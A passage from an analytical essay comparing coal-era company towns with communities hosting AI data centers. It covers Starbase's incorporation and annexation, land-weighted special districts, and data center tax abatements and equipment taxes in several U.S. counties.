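The percentages compare a county in the third quartile of coal employment with one that had no coal industry. For the later period, Elder used each county's coal employment in 1920, the industry's peak, to test whether the effects lasted after most of the mining jobs had gone. Public employment nearly recovered, but revenue and spending stayed lower into the late twentieth century, though the differences gradually shrank. Former coal counties are often poor, and poor counties collect less tax regardless of any history of company control. Elder reports largely the same results after controlling for county wealth,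 so poverty probably does not explain the whole gap.

The industry's political practices also continued after the companies lost their local power. In the University of Chicago Press's *Five Questions with Elizabeth Mitchell Elder*, an interview about a book that extends the study, Elder says prosecutors were still bringing vote-buying cases in West Virginia and Kentucky in the 2000s, when other local power brokers had replaced the companies. She considers residents' distrust of government there a rational response to what they had seen.

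### Evidence that workers did better than the stories suggest

The economist Price Fishback has argued that coal companies had less power over miners than their leases imply. If a miner could move to another mine, an owner who charged too much for rent or food had to pay higher wages to keep him. Singh reports that Fishback found each extra dollar of monthly rent went with about a dollar more in monthly wages. According to Boyd's summary of Fishback's work, rents were about the same as in independent towns, and camps with unusually good sanitation paid wages about 3.4 percent lower. Food in southern West Virginia cost 4.2 percent more in company stores than in independent ones, which Fishback took as the largest premium a store could charge for being nearby. Miners could draw their wages early in scrip, a private currency that the company store accepted. But most had no more than 60 percent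 of their pay deducted for it, and companies seldom carried the debt beyond two weeks.

The economist William Boal found in 1995 that West Virginia miners moved fairly quickly when another employer paid more. Even remote mines needed a railroad to ship coal, and the railroads carried passengers, so miners could leave by train.

Boyd's own comparison is less favorable to company towns. Food cost up to 15 percent less in districts such as Illinois and Ohio, where few miners lived in company towns, and real incomes in a district like Illinois were about 70 percent higher. Boyd concluded that miners moved easily within a district but not between districts. The price index covers only food, however. Company towns also may not explain the whole difference in income, because unions were strong in Illinois and Boal found that union mines paid much more by the mid-1920s. But keeping unions out was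 one reason companies closed their camps to outsiders.

Fishback's findings on pay and prices do not contradict Elder's findings on government, because a miner who disliked the superintendent could quit and leave but could not vote him out.

The strongest evidence for company provision comes from Costa Rica, where the United Fruit Company held a large land concession from 1899 to 1984. Méndez and Van Patten (2022), in *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development*, used census data from 1973 to 2011 to compare places on either side of the concession's boundary. Because the assignment of land was unrelated to the outcomes they study, differences at the boundary should reflect the company's presence. They found higher living standards inside it, and the advantage lasted. Company documents show that managers invested in schools and health care because they worried about attracting and keeping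 workers. Méndez and Van Patten also found that the company invested more where workers could move more easily. In a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they add that a dominant foreign firm's effect can turn negative where workers cannot leave.

Elder uses this to explain why coal turned out differently, suggesting that miners were not mobile enough to force companies to offer good services. This seems to conflict with Fishback and Boal, who found that miners moved readily. Boyd's result may reconcile the two, since miners who could reach only other camps in the same district would have gained little by moving if services were poor in all of them.

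Even good services create a risk for a town when the company pays for them directly. According to IZA World of Labor's *One-company towns*, a town that relies on one firm for both jobs and services is badly exposed when the firm runs into trouble. Coal output in Gary, West Virginia, fell 28 percent between 1955 and 1960, and the company cut 38 percent of its workforce. By 2020 the town had 772 people.

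### Company towns and data centers compared

| Feature | Company town | Data center |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | Mostly the firm's workers and their families | Mostly people with no job there |
| Housing | The firm was the landlord and could evict | Workers find their own, though construction can raise rents |
| Shops and services | The firm ran them or chose who did | The firm is a customer of the local utility or city |
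| Police | The firm often paid guards or deputies | The firm guards its own site |
| Tax base | Coal firms kept it small | The project enlarges it, though an abatement can cancel much of the bill |
| Use for local government | Little, and a strong one was a threat | Needed for permits, and often for water, land or tax terms |
| Ability to leave | None for a mine | High before construction, low afterward |

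AI firms do not have the power over residents' private lives that company-town owners had. Oracle cannot evict an Abilene family for signing a petition against its campus. Abilene's rising rents hurt tenants, but the increases come through the housing market and give the company no way to punish a particular person.

Elder's central finding does not carry over directly either. Coal companies held down what counties could collect, while Abilene's campus should add to the city's tax revenue even with the abatement. That money would make the government more capable only if the city spent some of it on staff who can oversee the project. Still, a data center owner needs roads, inspectors and often a water system, so it has reason to want a government that works. Lancium's land lies inside Abilene's city limits, whereas coal companies tried to stay outside any city's limits. But an owner may not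 want a government that can change the rules later. The exemption from future ordinances in DeKalb, Illinois, limits the city's authority without making the city poorer.

Counties that host data centers could have the same trouble valuing property that coal counties had. Many coal-county assessors lacked the resources to value minerals, and local newspapers in the 1920s described their assessments as guesswork. When Kentucky's state government later valued the deposits itself, it found about twice the wealth that local assessors had recorded. Most of a data center's value is in computers that lose value as they age, and the owner knows far more than a county assessor about what they cost and how long they will last. A county that relies on the owner's figures could undertax the owner for years without knowing.

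Before a data center is built, its developer can go to another county, so officials have reason to offer it good terms, and it has little need to control them. After construction, the buildings and power connections cannot move. Elder expects firms with fixed investments to involve themselves more deeply in local government, and a finished data center fits that description better than a proposed one. A finished data center is still less fixed than a coal seam, because the owner can decide not to replace aging computers, and most of the tax base would disappear with them.

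The Costa Rican result offers host communities little reassurance, because it depended on the company's need for workers. United Fruit kept paying for schools and clinics because it had to keep people from leaving year after year. A data center needs few workers, and its owner may need the town's consent only once. Any lasting benefit therefore has to come from a contract or taxes.

Elder expects a dominant industry to do much less damage where strong institutions already exist when it arrives, which helps identify the host communities most at risk. Companies captured coal counties because local governments were weak before the mines came, states did not intervene, no other large business competed for influence, and residents could not safely object. These conditions rarely all hold for a data center. States have intervened on both sides of data center disputes, residents have objected loudly,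 and Abilene had other employers and a functioning city government long before Stargate. A rural county with a small staff and no zoning is more like the coal counties.

The clearest difference between company towns and data center communities is the share of votes a company can control. The seven closed precincts in Huerfano County cast about 15 percent of the county's vote for sheriff, enough to decide the election. Oracle expects about 1,000 permanent jobs in Abilene, a city of 126,000, so even if every worker lived there and voted as the company wished, they would rarely decide an election. An AI firm can win elections through its employees only where they make up most of the electorate, as they do in Starbase.

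## Cities and districts run by a company

Most voters in Starbase, a city on the southern tip of Texas, have ties to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. SpaceX arrived there in 2014 and took over Musk's AI company, xAI, in early 2026. Its executives hold two of the three seats on the city's governing commission. The city exists because of rockets, and xAI's existing data centers are in and around Memphis, Tennessee, under governments that SpaceX does not run. In November 2026, however, SpaceX's plan for a $24 billion data center inside Starbase's limits became public. The commission will vote on a tax break for it on December 9.

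### Who could vote

After 2014, SpaceX and its employees bought houses and land in Boca Chica Village, a small settlement near the beach. Only a handful of earlier residents remain, according to Planning Magazine's *SpaceX Gets a Crash Course in Launching a Company Town*. By the election, the company estimated that it owned all but 10 of the properties in the area.

In Texas, a community of 201 to 4,999 people can become a Type C city. If it has fewer than 2,000 people, it can initially cover no more than two square miles. A tenth of the voters must sign a petition, and the county judge then orders an election in which only residents of the proposed city can vote. Several SpaceX employees filed such a petition in December 2024, and the Cameron County judge, Eddie Treviño, approved it two months later.

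Just under 500 people lived in the proposed city, and 283 of them were registered to vote. At least two-thirds of those voters worked for SpaceX or had signed the petition, according to an analysis cited in the Texas Tribune's *SpaceX launch site likely to become Texas’ next city after today’s election*. On May 3, 2025, voters approved the new city 212 to 6. All three candidates for the commission ran unopposed.

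SpaceX already employed much of the electorate and owned most of the land the voters lived on, so it did not need to guard the polls as the coal companies did in Huerfano County. The result is weak evidence about whether anyone was overruled, because people who disliked the plan mostly lived outside the boundary. Residents of Brownsville, a city of more than 190,000 about 20 miles away, had no vote.

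### What the city can do

A Type C city has a mayor and two commissioners, who serve two-year terms. It can tax property at up to $1.50 per $100 of value, adopt zoning and take land by eminent domain. According to the Texas Tribune's *Starbase, the SpaceX site, is likely Texas’ next city*, it must also hold a public meeting at least once a month and open its records on request. SpaceX had neither duty when it managed the area's roads and utilities under agreements with the county.

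Incorporation also let Starbase write its own land use rules instead of following those of Cameron County, which had sometimes refused SpaceX's requests. In November 2024, SpaceX asked the county to relax its rules on lot frontage so that the company could build more homes on four lots, and the county denied the request. Starbase's first zoning ordinance passed unanimously in June 2025 over the objections of several landowners, and it zoned SpaceX's sites as heavy industrial.

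Starbase's mayor, Bobby Peden, is SpaceX's vice president for testing and launches in Texas. Commissioner Jordan Buss is its senior director of environmental, health and safety, according to the city's *City Commission* page. A former SpaceX employee first held the third seat. Lois Wallace, who runs clinical trials remotely for a pharmaceutical company, has held it since January 2026. In 2025, Buss presented to the county the city's case for managing beach erosion, while his job at SpaceX covered the company's environmental compliance.

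### Who may close the beach

Boca Chica Beach is public, and the only road to it passes the launch site. Cameron County used to decide when to close the beach for launches, and it typically granted SpaceX's requests. In 2025 the Texas legislature took that power from the county, although the county judge and commissioners publicly opposed the change.

The legislature assigned the power over beach closures to the Texas Space Commission, a state body, which soon issued a standing order that lets the city of Starbase close the beach. Planning Magazine calls the city's resulting authority "virtually unilateral". In practice, a city led by SpaceX executives chooses when to close the beach for SpaceX, though the commission could presumably change or withdraw its order.

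The county still had a say over the beach's upkeep and voluntarily gave up part of it. Under a separate agreement, Starbase maintains a stretch of the beach and sets rules for construction and special events there, the Texas Tribune reports. Any organized gathering of more than 25 people that may affect access or the dunes needs a city permit. Treviño supported the arrangement, which resembled one the county already had with the resort city of South Padre Island.

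Residents cannot easily challenge the closures in court. In June 2026 the Texas Supreme Court ruled unanimously against environmental groups that had sued over them. The court held that the state constitution protects public access to beaches but does not give private groups the right to enforce that access in court (Langford and Lindell, 2026, *Texas Supreme Court blocks bid to stop SpaceX beach closures*). That leaves enforcement to public officials, and the state has already supported the launches.

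### How the city grew

On September 21, 2026, Starbase annexed 7,133 acres, growing from roughly 1,000 acres to about 8,100. The area has 280 property owners. The City of Starbase's *C-4 Annexation* page describes the procedure as consent-based, but *SpaceX's futuristic city of Starbase finalizes massive 7,100-acre annexation* (Mosbrucker-Garza, 2026) reports that the annexation was neither requested nor voluntary, though at least 12 landowners signed in support.

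To annex an area with fewer than 200 people, a Texas city needs signatures from more than half of the registered voters. If those voters own half the land or less, it also needs signatures from more than half of the landowners. Twelve of 280 owners is far less than half, so the city's case must rest on the voters' signatures alone or on many more owners' signatures. Sofia Benavides, the county commissioner for the area, thought the law clearly allowed the expansion and told NPR there was "nothing that we can do to stop it" (*Elon Musk's Starbase wants to expand in south Texas*, 2026).

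These landowners are a better test of control than the original voters. Many own land in the city but don't live there, so they can't vote in its elections, even though its commission now zones their property and can tax it.

The data center site covers about 445 acres near the Port of Brownsville and was part of Brownsville until August 2026. SpaceX offered the city up to $220 million for water projects if it released the land. The offer came about a week and a half before a special Saturday meeting and would expire the day of the meeting. Garcia (2026), in *SpaceX to fund up to $220M in Brownsville water projects*, reports that the commissioners accepted unanimously after six hours, giving up their power to zone the site. Brownsville's mayor, John Cowen, said he believed SpaceX would use the site to move rockets to barges.

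Three days later, the Brownsville commission was due to discuss a 90-day moratorium on data centers, according to the San Antonio Current. By November, the land was inside Starbase, where the Brownsville moratorium could not apply, and the plan was to build a data center on it.

Cowen defended the vote in KRGV's *'I did not feel comfortable'* (2026), a local television report. The vacant land had earned the city only $200 to $250 a year in property tax, and he said it would have left Brownsville however the commissioners voted. If he was right, Brownsville could have refused the money but not kept the land, which gave SpaceX a stronger position than a firm has in an ordinary bargain. But the commissioners could have learned more about the site's intended use before giving up their power over it, and SpaceX refused to wait even until Tuesday.

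### A tax break from one's own employees

Starbase described the project in its hearing notice as a "gas-fired power plant and super-compute facility". In its application to the county, SpaceX estimated a taxable value of $13.8 billion in the first year and about 500 permanent jobs. Giella (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX data centers face key votes on same day* that SpaceX wants the city to forgive all of its property tax on the project for ten years. At the estimated value, every 10 cents of city tax per $100 of value would otherwise bring in $13.8 million a year. The city had about 600 people before the annexation.

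Because the two SpaceX employees are a majority of Starbase's commission, Texas law lets them vote on matters that specially affect the company if they disclose their interest in it. The law normally requires a local official who gets more than a tenth of their income from a business to disclose that interest and abstain from such votes. But if most members of the body have to disclose a similar interest, and do, they may all vote. The exception keeps small councils from being unable to act.

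The commission also has little reason to bargain hard. Ordinary officials grant abatements because they fear losing the investment or hope it will win them votes. Peden and Buss would be negotiating with their own employer, which could fire them without an election.

SpaceX made a similar request to Cameron County, whose commissioners are independent of the company. On November 17 they voted 3-2 against advancing it to a second meeting, where they would have examined the finances in detail (Marigny, 2026, *Cameron County rejects SpaceX tax break request*). The refusal doesn't block the project, but the county keeps its own claim to tax revenue. SpaceX also plans a $50 billion campus in Cochise County, Arizona, where the planning commission is due to vote on a land use permit on the same day as Starbase's hearing. The state attorney general, Kris Mayes, has asked the commission to postpone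 the vote.

Texas can still constrain what Starbase does. The project needed a state air permit, which it has received. Hiar and Webb (2026) report in *Musk seeking tax breaks for $24B data center in SpaceX’s hometown* that a state senator has filed a bill to bar cities and counties from granting tax abatements to data centers. The legislature convenes on January 12, about a month after Starbase's vote, so the city could sign its agreement before lawmakers act.

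### Districts in which land votes

A company can also hold public power without running a city. A special district is a public body with limited powers over a defined area, and some states let landowners elect its board, with larger landowners getting more votes. Disney used this route in Florida, where the legislature created the Reedy Creek Improvement District in 1967. The district covered about 25,000 acres around the future Walt Disney World. Each acre carried one vote, so Disney chose all five supervisors. Supervisors had to own land in the district, so Disney arranged for them to hold small parcels.

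The district ran roads, drainage, utilities and a fire department, wrote building codes and issued bonds. Its charter allowed it to build a nuclear power plant. The two cities inside it, Bay Lake and Lake Buena Vista, together had a few dozen residents, mostly Disney employees and their families.

Disney controlled the district for 56 years and lost it over an unrelated dispute. In 2022 the company criticized a state law that restricted classroom teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity. Governor Ron DeSantis and the legislature responded in 2023 by putting the district under a board that the governor appoints. Just before the handover, the outgoing supervisors signed an agreement that would have limited the new board's control over development for decades. The new board rejected it, and the two sides settled in 2024. This shows that a state can quickly end a company's control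 of a district, although Florida did so to punish speech rather than to give residents a vote.

Votes by acreage depart from the rule of one person, one vote, which the U.S. Supreme Court applied to general local governments in 1968. The Court allowed an exception in *Salyer Land Co. v. Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District* (1973). The district stored and delivered water across 193,000 acres of California farmland, where 77 people lived. Landowners voted in proportion to the value of their land, and one farming company, J.G. Boswell, could elect a majority of the board. Six justices upheld the system because the district had a narrow purpose and its costs fell on the landowners. Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting, called the result "a corporate political kingdom undreamed of by those who wrote our Constitution".

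In *Ball v. James* (1981) the Court extended the exception, five to four, to a much larger body. Arizona's Salt River district allotted votes by acreage, though it sold electricity to hundreds of thousands of people and covered an area with almost half the state's population. The majority treated the power business as incidental to delivering water. It also stressed that the district could not tax property or sales, make laws governing people's conduct, or run schools and streets. That reasoning would not cover a landowner-elected body that zones and polices a town. Reedy Creek, with its building codes and land use powers, came close to that limit.

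### Nevada's innovation zones

In 2021 Nevada's governor, Steve Sisolak, proposed letting technology companies form "innovation zones" with powers much like a county's. A company could apply if it owned at least 50,000 acres of contiguous, undeveloped land, committed $250 million at first and $1 billion over ten years, and worked in a listed field, such as artificial intelligence. A three-member board, initially appointed by the governor, could levy taxes, set up courts and create school districts. The obvious candidate was Blockchains, a company that had about 67,000 acres in Storey County and planned to build a city there.

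The county's commissioners opposed losing their territory. In April Sisolak asked lawmakers to study the idea instead of passing it, and Blockchains withdrew in October. Today's data centers would exceed the investment threshold many times over but fall far short of the land requirement, since even Abilene's campus covers only 1,100 acres. A legislature could adapt the idea to AI firms by lowering the land requirement alone.

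### Could a data center campus govern itself?

A data center alone doesn't have the 201 residents needed to form a city in Texas. Its owner could build housing for enough workers and their families to reach that number, but they would have to want to live there. SpaceX, for example, expects 500 permanent jobs at its campus. Vernon, an industrial city near Los Angeles, had only 112 residents in 2010, along with tens of thousands of workers. The city government owned most of the homes, so officials were landlords to their own voters. When newcomers moved into a building in 2006 and tried to run for the council, the city had them evicted.

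A company can control a special district even if no one lives there. In Florida, landowners elect the board of a community development district, a common way to finance new suburbs, with one vote per acre. Residents begin to take over the board after six years, but only once the district has at least 250 registered voters. A district containing only a data center would never have that many, so the owner could control the board indefinitely. The board could build roads and water systems and borrow money for them, but it could not zone land or approve the data center. A company that wants those powers has to persuade a legislature to grant them, as Disney did.

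SpaceX avoids both problems because the voters at its rocket site elect the commission that governs the data center land several miles away. Few AI developers have a nearby city to extend, and many do not own their sites. If Abilene's campus became a district that allotted votes by acreage, the votes would go to Lancium, which owns the land, and OpenAI would have none.

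## Tax deals and dependence on one taxpayer

Outside Starbase, a firm's power over local officials usually comes through the budget. A county that pays its deputies with one company's taxes has reason not to upset that company. The strength of that reason depends on how much the company pays each year and who can later change the terms of the tax deal.

### A worked example

Suppose a campus costs $5 billion, of which $1 billion is land and buildings and $4 billion is computers. The county taxes all property at 1 percent of its assessed value and collects $30 million a year from everyone else. The land and buildings hold their value, so the ordinary tax on them is $10 million a year.

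Assessors lower a computer's taxable value each year as it ages. Prince William County, Virginia, taxes computers on 50 percent of their purchase price in the first year and on 5 percent once they are five years old, according to its *2025 Data Center Industry Tax Revenue Report* (2026). The example uses 35, 20 and 10 percent for the years between, and assumes that the company replaces all its computers every five years at the same price.

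The county and the company sign a ten-year deal. The county abates 80 percent of the tax on the buildings, which leaves $2 million a year. It also accepts a $3 million annual payment in lieu of taxes on the computers. The company therefore pays $5 million a year, whatever the computers are worth.

| Year | Taxable value of computers | Bill without a deal | Share of county revenue | Bill with the deal | Share of county revenue |
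|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.0 billion | $30 million | 50% | $5 million | 14% |
| 2 | $1.4 billion | $24 million | 44% | $5 million | 14% |
| 3 | $0.8 billion | $18 million | 38% | $5 million | 14% |
| 4 | $0.4 billion | $14 million | 32% | $5 million | 14% |
| 5 | $0.2 billion | $12 million | 29% | $5 million | 14% |
| 6 to 10 | Same cycle, new computers | $30 million, falling to $12 million | 50%, falling to 29% | $5 million | 14% |
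| 11, if the company buys new computers | $2.0 billion | $30 million | 50% | $30 million | 50% |
| 11, if it keeps the old ones | $0.2 billion | $12 million | 29% | $12 million | 29% |

Ordinary tax bills would total $196 million over ten years. The deal brings in $50 million, so the county gives up $146 million. In return, it gets the campus and a steady income. Without a deal, the campus's taxes would fall by $18 million between the first year and the fifth, and a county that had hired staff based on first-year revenue would have to lay them off or raise other taxes.

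The deal also delays the county's dependence on the campus. For ten years the campus supplies a seventh of county revenue. When the abatement ends, that share could rise to half if the company buys new computers. The purchase would bring the county $18 million in year 11, more than half of what all other taxpayers contribute, so the company would be in a strong position to ask for an extension in year 10, before buying them.

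### Amazon in Morrow County

Morrow County, in eastern Oregon, has about 12,000 residents, cheap power and access to the Columbia River. Amazon's cloud company, Amazon Web Services, began signing property tax agreements there in 2012, according to OPB's *Morrow County seeks better data center tax deal with Amazon* (2022). It signed them with an enterprise zone that the county runs jointly with the Port of Morrow, a public body. Under Oregon law, a company in such a zone can pay no property tax on a new facility during construction and for up to 15 years afterward if it meets conditions on investment, jobs and wages. OPB's *Amazon Expanding Data Centers In NE Oregon, Reaping Massive Tax Breaks* describes a second state program that offers tax reductions of similar length.

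By May 2022 Amazon was paying a third of all property tax in the county, even though most of the value of its data centers was exempt, according to Blue Mountain Eagle's *Amazon seeks tax breaks for 5 new data centers* (2022). The company wanted exemptions for at least five more data centers, a project of nearly $12 billion, and county officials pressed for better terms than before. A year later the port's five commissioners unanimously gave Amazon the last approval it needed. Fortune (2023) reported that the tax breaks were worth an estimated $1 billion.

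An accounting standard requires American governments to disclose the revenue they give up through tax abatements. The Morrow County Assessor's *2025-26 GASB 77 Declarations* lists $140.9 million in abated taxes across all companies and all public bodies that levy taxes in the county. The county government gave up $35.1 million of that, including $28.5 million on six Amazon projects. Wind farms, a gas power plant and a potato processor make up most of the rest of the county government's share. Without the abatements, the main school district's ordinary levy would have brought in $31.9 million more, $27.2 million of it from Amazon.

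The school figure overstates what pupils lose, because Oregon's funding formula replaces much of a district's missing local tax with state money. Taxpayers across Oregon therefore bear much of the cost of a decision made in Morrow County. The totals also rest on the assumption that Amazon would have built everything even if it had to pay full tax.

Morrow County's officials were competing with neighboring governments while they negotiated with Amazon. Data Center Dynamics reports that neighboring Umatilla County and the city of Hermiston granted Amazon tax exemptions in return for a payment in lieu of taxes of at least $2 million a year, plus $1 million for each additional data center. Amazon already had data centers in both counties and could expand in either.

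### Towns smaller than their taxpayer

Ellendale, North Dakota, has about 1,100 people. Applied Digital, a developer that leases data center space to the cloud company CoreWeave, built a campus just outside the town and in early 2025 volunteered to have it annexed. The town's taxable value was $3.5 million at the end of that year, and Mayor Don Flaherty expects it to grow more than tenfold over several years (Dura 2026, *Officials tout population growth, larger tax base, other benefits of data centers*). North Dakota taxes commercial property on 5 percent of its market value, so the $3.5 million represents roughly $75 million of property.

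If the forecast holds, about 90% of the town's future tax base will be property added after 2025, most of it presumably Applied Digital's. The town has already used the new money to freeze utility rates and give residents a break from special assessments. But North Dakota generally does not tax business equipment, so Ellendale's revenue depends on buildings and land, which lose value much more slowly than chips.

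Flaherty rejects the idea that Applied Digital is "a corporate giant that tells us what to do". Dave Nehring, the company's regional director, said it sought no special treatment on property tax in Ellendale and should pay like any other industrial user. The company expects to be the state's largest property taxpayer by 2028 or 2029, at more than $25 million a year. Nothing in Ellendale's record shows the company overruling the town. But they haven't yet had a serious disagreement over money, and when they do, the town's budget will be far more exposed.

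De Soto, Kansas, a town of 7,000 near Kansas City, is considering a 600-megawatt data center from Beale Industries. Mayor Rick Walker expects it to bring in $10 million a year, more than the city's current spending budget of $8.8 million, according to Straight Arrow's *The big reason small cities want data centers*. The money would come from a fee on every kilowatt-hour sold in the city and from sales tax on electricity. The city is also offering a ten-year property tax abatement, after which Walker expects another $2 million a year.

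De Soto's income would depend on how much electricity the computers use rather than what they are worth, so it would not shrink as they aged, but it would end if they stopped running. Walker wants to spend the money on a community center costing $30 million to $40 million and says the city will not build it without the data center. A one-time project is a safer use of such money than salaries, though the city would still have to heat and staff the building if the revenue fell.

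### The treadmill in Loudoun County

Loudoun County, Virginia, outside Washington, has the world's largest concentration of data centers. The oldest is nearly 30 years old, and many serve the wider internet rather than AI. *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026) reports that the county expects $1.3 billion in tax revenue from them this year, about 38 percent of the general fund, which pays for most county services. *FY 2027 Budget* (Loudoun Coalition, 2026), a civic group's summary, attributes 45 percent of local taxes and 69 percent of new tax revenue in fiscal 2027 to data centers. The sites cover less than 3 percent of the county's land, according to *Workloads, Watts, and Where They Land* (Rizer, 2025), slides by the county's economic development director.

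Homeowners have benefited from a lower real property tax rate, which Columbia Gorge News reports the county cut from $1.145 per $100 in 2016 to $0.805 in 2025. But aging equipment brings in less tax each year, so the county has had to keep approving new data centers to maintain its revenue, according to Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026). One retired teacher told a county open house that she would pay up to $1,500 more a year in property tax to stop new data centers, but elected officials also answer to residents who would not.

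Loudoun's county administrator, Tim Hemstreet, has warned that trouble in this one industry could create "a huge budget problem very quickly", Bisnow reports. The county has since created a reserve, funded with about 10 percent of its data center revenue, to cover years when receipts fall short of the forecast. In its latest budget, the county also puts more of its data center revenue into construction it would otherwise have borrowed for. If the revenue falls, it can delay a road more easily than it can dismiss police officers. Local taxes will pay for $1.25 billion of the six-year building program, up from $903 million in the program two years earlier.

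Loudoun depends fiscally on an industry rather than on one taxpayer. Its dozens of data centers have many owners, who would have to act together to threaten the county, and no single firm can take credit for its schools. Officials in Morrow County or Ellendale, by contrast, know which company's departure would hurt.

### Do tax breaks decide where data centers go?

A tax abatement costs a county money only if the company would have built there anyway. Economists use the term "but-for rate" for the share of subsidized investment that the subsidy caused. Hill (2026) reviews the research on this rate in *Welcome the Plants, Question the Abatements*, written for the American Institute for Economic Research, a free-market think tank. In 2018, the economist Timothy Bartik examined 34 estimates and put the rate at about 12 percent, with a plausible range of 2 to 25 percent.

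Nathan Jensen, who teaches government at the University of Texas at Austin, reached a similar figure for a Texas program, since expired, that let school districts limit taxes on large industrial projects. His *Bargaining and the Effectiveness of Economic Development Incentives* (2018) estimated that only about 15 percent of the projects depended on the program. Cailin Slattery and Owen Zidar, in *Evaluating State and Local Business Incentives* (2020), found that the average individually negotiated deal gave a company about $178 million in return for a promise of 1,500 jobs, with little evidence that such deals raise growth more broadly.

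These studies mostly cover factories and offices, and data centers may respond more to taxes because so much of their cost is taxable equipment. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2019 that 90 percent of the investment by companies using the state's sales tax exemption for data centers would not have come without it. Applied Digital called a planned South Dakota campus impossible without a state tax exemption that had failed to pass, according to New Project Media's *Applied Digital 430 MW data center project's progress*, though a company asking for an exemption has an incentive to say this. xAI, however, sought no tax break for its first data center in Memphis, where speed mattered more.

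In the worked example, accepting the deal brings the county $50 million over ten years. Refusing it brings $196 million if the company comes anyway and nothing if it doesn't. Refusing is the better bet unless the chance of losing the project is above about 74 percent. If the county also counts the ten years after the deal, when it would collect full tax, the threshold falls to about 37 percent. Both thresholds leave out interest and the cost of serving the campus. Refusing is the better bet at Bartik's 12 percent, which is below both thresholds, and accepting is better at the Virginia auditors' 90 percent, which is above both.

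The county doesn't know which figure applies to its own project, while the company knows what other offers it has. Jensen told Straight Arrow that this is like playing poker "where the other side sees your hand". Jensen adds that politicians can claim credit for a project that arrives with an abatement, so they have a reason to offer one even when it doesn't affect the company's decision. Competition between neighboring counties makes this worse, since an abatement may determine which county gets a campus without bringing new investment to the region.

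The effect on jobs is positive but modest. Straight Arrow reports a Brookings Institution estimate that counties with major data centers had gained 2,000 to 4,000 private jobs six years after construction. Estimates that ignore how fast those counties were already growing are three times too high. Hill also cites a 2026 study by Bahar and Wright, which found that employment in the information sector rose about 23 percent in counties that accumulated at least four data centers. Single sites that rent space to many customers had no significant effect. For a small county with one campus, the case for the project therefore rests mainly on tax revenue, which an abatement reduces.

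### Bargaining before and after construction

One argument holds that dependence gives a firm power because residents come to expect the benefits its taxes pay for. Once a county has used the new revenue to lower tax rates, for example, no official wants to raise them again. On this view, officials become careful with the firm even if it never threatens them, and its power grows each year that the county spends the money.

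In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described the opposite movement, which he called the obsolescing bargain. A government with an undeveloped ore deposit has to offer a company generous terms, because the company can go elsewhere and may lose its whole investment if the deposit disappoints. Once the mine is running, the risk has passed, the company cannot take the shafts and railway away, and the government has learned how the business works. The government now finds the original terms too generous and raises taxes or demands a share of the company. Chile nationalized its large American-owned copper mines in 1971.

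Stephen Kobrin tested the idea on manufacturing in 1987 and concluded that bargains there generally did not become obsolete with time, partly because host countries still needed the companies' changing technology. A data center in some ways resembles both a mine, because its buildings can't be moved, and a factory, because its computers need regular replacement.

### Two Virginia counties that raised the tax

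In 2017 Henrico County, outside Richmond, cut its tax on data center computers from $3.50 to $0.40 per $100 of assessed value to attract the industry (*Henrico County Board of Supervisors Approves Substantial Tax Rate Cut*, PR Newswire, 2017). In 2025, with the industry established, the county raised the rate to $2.60. Officials expected the increase to bring in another $13.6 million, which would partly pay for tax relief for homeowners and other businesses (*Henrico's proposed budget offers sweeping tax relief for homeowners, businesses*, Henrico County, 2025).

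This is close to what Vernon would predict. But Henrico still considered future investors, noting that the new rate would be below the state average of $3.09 and at least a dollar below northern Virginia's. Nearby Chesterfield County charges only 24 cents, The Richmonder reports, but a company cannot move a finished building there. Henrico has also put the real estate taxes from its data centers into affordable housing, which had helped 108 new homeowners after two years, according to *Henrico uses data center taxes to produce affordable housing* (Brockelman, 2026).

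Prince William County, next to Loudoun, went further. It charged $1.25 per $100 on computers from 2012 to 2019 and has raised the rate every year since, to $4.50 for 2026. Over that period data centers kept arriving:

| Tax year | Rate per $100 | Tax on data center computers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1.25 | $20.3 million |
| 2021 | $1.50 | $34.1 million |
| 2023 | $2.15 | $66.4 million |
| 2024 | $3.70 | $123.9 million |
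| 2025 | $4.15 | $218.1 million |

Companies finished ten data center buildings in the county in 2025 and had 17 more under construction. The county's tax rate on computers applies to every business, but data centers pay about 99 percent of the tax. Supervisor Kenny Boddye, who proposed the latest increase, described it in Occoquan District's *Prince William County Fiscal Year 2027 Budget* as moving more of the tax burden from residents to data centers. The same budget lowered the property tax rate for homeowners.

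The companies stayed partly because the tax is small compared with the cost of the equipment. On the worked example's schedule, a company that keeps its computers for five years pays tax on a total of 120 percent of their purchase price. The tax therefore comes to 1.5 percent of the price at a rate of $1.25 per $100, and 5.4 percent at $4.50. The difference of about 4 percent of the price is a lot of money on billions of dollars of computers, but companies short of power and fiber connections were evidently willing to pay it.

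By the test for political control, the companies did not control either county's tax rate. Both counties raised a tax that the companies would have preferred to keep low, and did so to benefit residents. But the counties were in an unusually strong position, because northern Virginia has fiber networks that few places can match and both counties have other large taxpayers. Prince William forecasts $334.7 million from its whole tax on business equipment in fiscal 2027, about 16 percent of the general fund revenue listed in Prince William County's *Revenues* (2026). A town in Ellendale's position would take a much larger risk by raising such a tax.

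### Who decides when to buy new chips

Loudoun County learned in 2021 how much its budget depended on the companies' purchasing. It had expected data center equipment worth $11.2 billion but found only $10.1 billion, which left it $60 million short in tax revenue, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Loudoun County budget hit by data center $60m tax revenue shortfall*. Operators had fitted out new buildings slowly and kept old servers longer. County staff thought chip shortages might explain this. No company was trying to punish the county, but a deliberate cutback of the same size would have had the same effect on its budget.

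Prince William County reports that companies have since stretched the life of ordinary servers from three or four years to five or six. That makes the county's revenue steadier. AI chips are an exception, because companies upgrade them sooner or move them to other sites. A firm with campuses in several states could put its newest chips where taxes are lowest and send older ones to a county that had raised its rate. It would need no permission and could give a technical reason.

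A firm's threat to keep old chips to reduce its equipment tax is weaker than it looks while electricity is scarce. Few buildings have large power connections, and a firm that leaves old chips in one wastes power it has struggled to get. The lost computing capacity would be worth more than the tax saved. This could change if power became plentiful or demand for AI fell, and counties that tax equipment would be affected first. Revenue from taxes on buildings, as in Ellendale, or on electricity, as De Soto plans, depends less on which chips the firm installs.

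### Terms that outlast the officials who signed them

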